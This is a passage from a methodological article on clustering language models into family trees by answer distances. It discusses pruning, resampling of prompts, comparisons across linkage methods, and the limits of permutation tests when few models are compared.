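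Large families are especially vulnerable to errors in the distances between models. The 30 Qwen models in Bruckner's census have 435 distances among themselves and 4,050 to the other 135 models, and a large enough error in any one of these distances could make the family fail.

In a valid cluster, every member's nearest neighbour must also be a member. In the census, no family with at least eight models met this condition, so none of them could appear complete in a pruned tree. Smaller groups within those families might still appear.

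A pruned tree is therefore more useful alongside the full trees than in place of them. A group that survives pruning doesn't depend on the choice among single, complete and average linkage, but a deleted group may be either an effect of the linkage or a real family with one unusual member or poor measurement. Researchers can help readers judge by publishing the two distances that made each deleted group fail, as in the seven-model table.

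Pruning also can't correct the distances. In the earlier ancestry example, every linkage wrongly grouped two base models, and pruning would keep that pair because it is a valid cluster.

### Testing prompts and linkages together

A tree can also change depending on which questions the researchers happened to ask. To estimate this effect, they can resample the questions. From a test of 305 questions, they draw 305 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the matrix and rebuild the tree, and repeat the whole process perhaps 200 times.

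Each resample should keep all the models' answers to a question together, because every distance in the matrix depends on the same questions. Prompts that are versions of one question should also stay together. Scherrer and colleagues, for example, put each moral dilemma in six forms, so the unit to resample would be the dilemma. Treating the forms as separate questions would make the tree look more stable than it is.

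If the researchers use average linkage for all 200 trees, they learn how much an average-linkage tree depends on the prompts, but nothing about the other linkages. A group could appear in all 200 trees and still be absent from every complete-linkage tree.

A crossed design tests both effects:

1. Draw a new set of prompts and calculate one distance matrix.
2. Build trees from that matrix with single, complete, average and Ward linkage, using a Euclidean form of the distances for Ward linkage.
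3. Cut each tree at the same range of group numbers.
4. Repeat for 200 sets of prompts, which gives 800 trees.
5. Calculate the average ARI between trees that share a linkage but not a set of prompts, and between trees that share a set of prompts but not a linkage.

If the ARI is high across prompts but low across linkages, the groups depend on the choice of linkage, and more data won't change that. If it is low across prompts but high across linkages, the researchers need more or better prompts. If it is low across both, they need to account for both the prompts and the linkage.

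We applied four linkages to the three earlier versions of the seven-model matrix, in which g scored 15.5, 15.9 and 17.0, to get 12 trees. When each tree is cut into two groups, the average ARI is 0.24 between trees with the same linkage but different scores for g, and 0.31 between trees with the same score but different linkages. Both changes therefore rearrange the families. The three scores were hand-picked, so we can't use the sizes of these effects to predict what would happen with real prompts.

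Counting how often two models share a group makes the result easier to read.

| Pair of models | Developers | Trees in which they share a group, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | X and X | 12 |
| c and d | Y and Y | 12 |
| e and f | Z and Z | 12 |
| f and g | Z and Z | 9 |
| a and c | X and Y | 8 |
| c and e | Y and Z | 7 |

Developer Y's model c shares a group with X's model a in eight trees and with Z's model e in seven. In some trees, all three are in the same group. Readers can see from these counts that the data don't settle whether Y resembles X or Z more, which no single tree would show.

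Testing whether the groups in a tree are stable requires rebuilding the tree from each resample. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied how language models represent six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. He trained a simple classifier for each concern on a model's internal activity. This gave six directions, which he clustered by Ward linkage on one minus their cosine. To check stability, he resampled the 32 pairs of training sentences for each concern 200 times and measured how far each direction moved.

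In the model's middle and late layers, the directions were mostly stable, with an average cosine above 0.8 between the resampled and original versions. The groups may still be unstable, because a small change in direction can alter a merge that was decided by a small margin. The most consistent grouping, of care with sanctity, appeared in 10 of the model's 16 layers. Rebuilding the tree for each of the 200 samples with several linkages would show how stable that grouping is.

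### When there are too few models for a test

Researchers may also want to test whether the groups match known labels, such as the models' developers. A permutation test does this by reassigning the labels in every possible way and counting how often the match is at least as good as the match with the real labels. With few models there are few possible assignments, so even a perfect match may not be convincing.

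Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the six moral concerns divide into two groups of three, as a theory in moral psychology predicts. Six concerns can be divided this way in only 10 ways, because the 20 ways to choose three of them count each division twice. The lowest possible p-value is 1/10, so no result could have met the usual threshold of 0.05.

For the smaller of the study's two main models, the p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, and the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth out of the ten. The study found no support for the theory's grouping, but its test couldn't have found significant support. Changing the linkage wouldn't change this, because the test compares average cosines within and between groups and doesn't use the tree.

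The same limit applies to small sets of language models. The next table gives the lowest possible p-value for several sets of family sizes, when the labels only mark which models belong together.

| Models and families | Different divisions | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Six models in two families of three | 10 | 0.10 |
| Six models in three pairs | 15 | 0.067 |
| Eight models in two families of four | 35 | 0.029 |
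| Seven models in families of two, two and three | 105 | 0.0095 |

Three developers with two models each are too few for a permutation test to give a significant result at 0.05, however clearly their models separate. If researchers try several linkages and report the one that matches the developers best, the test has to repeat that choice. For each reassignment of the labels, they should compare all the trees they tried and keep the best match.

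At three groups, complete linkage matches the developers of the seven invented models exactly. Only one of the 105 possible divisions into groups of these sizes does so, which gives a p-value of 1/105, or about 0.01. But the permutation test treats the scores as fixed. If g's score rises from 15.9 to 17.0, the same linkage gives the groups ab, cdef and g, and the ARI with the developers falls from 1 to 0.31.
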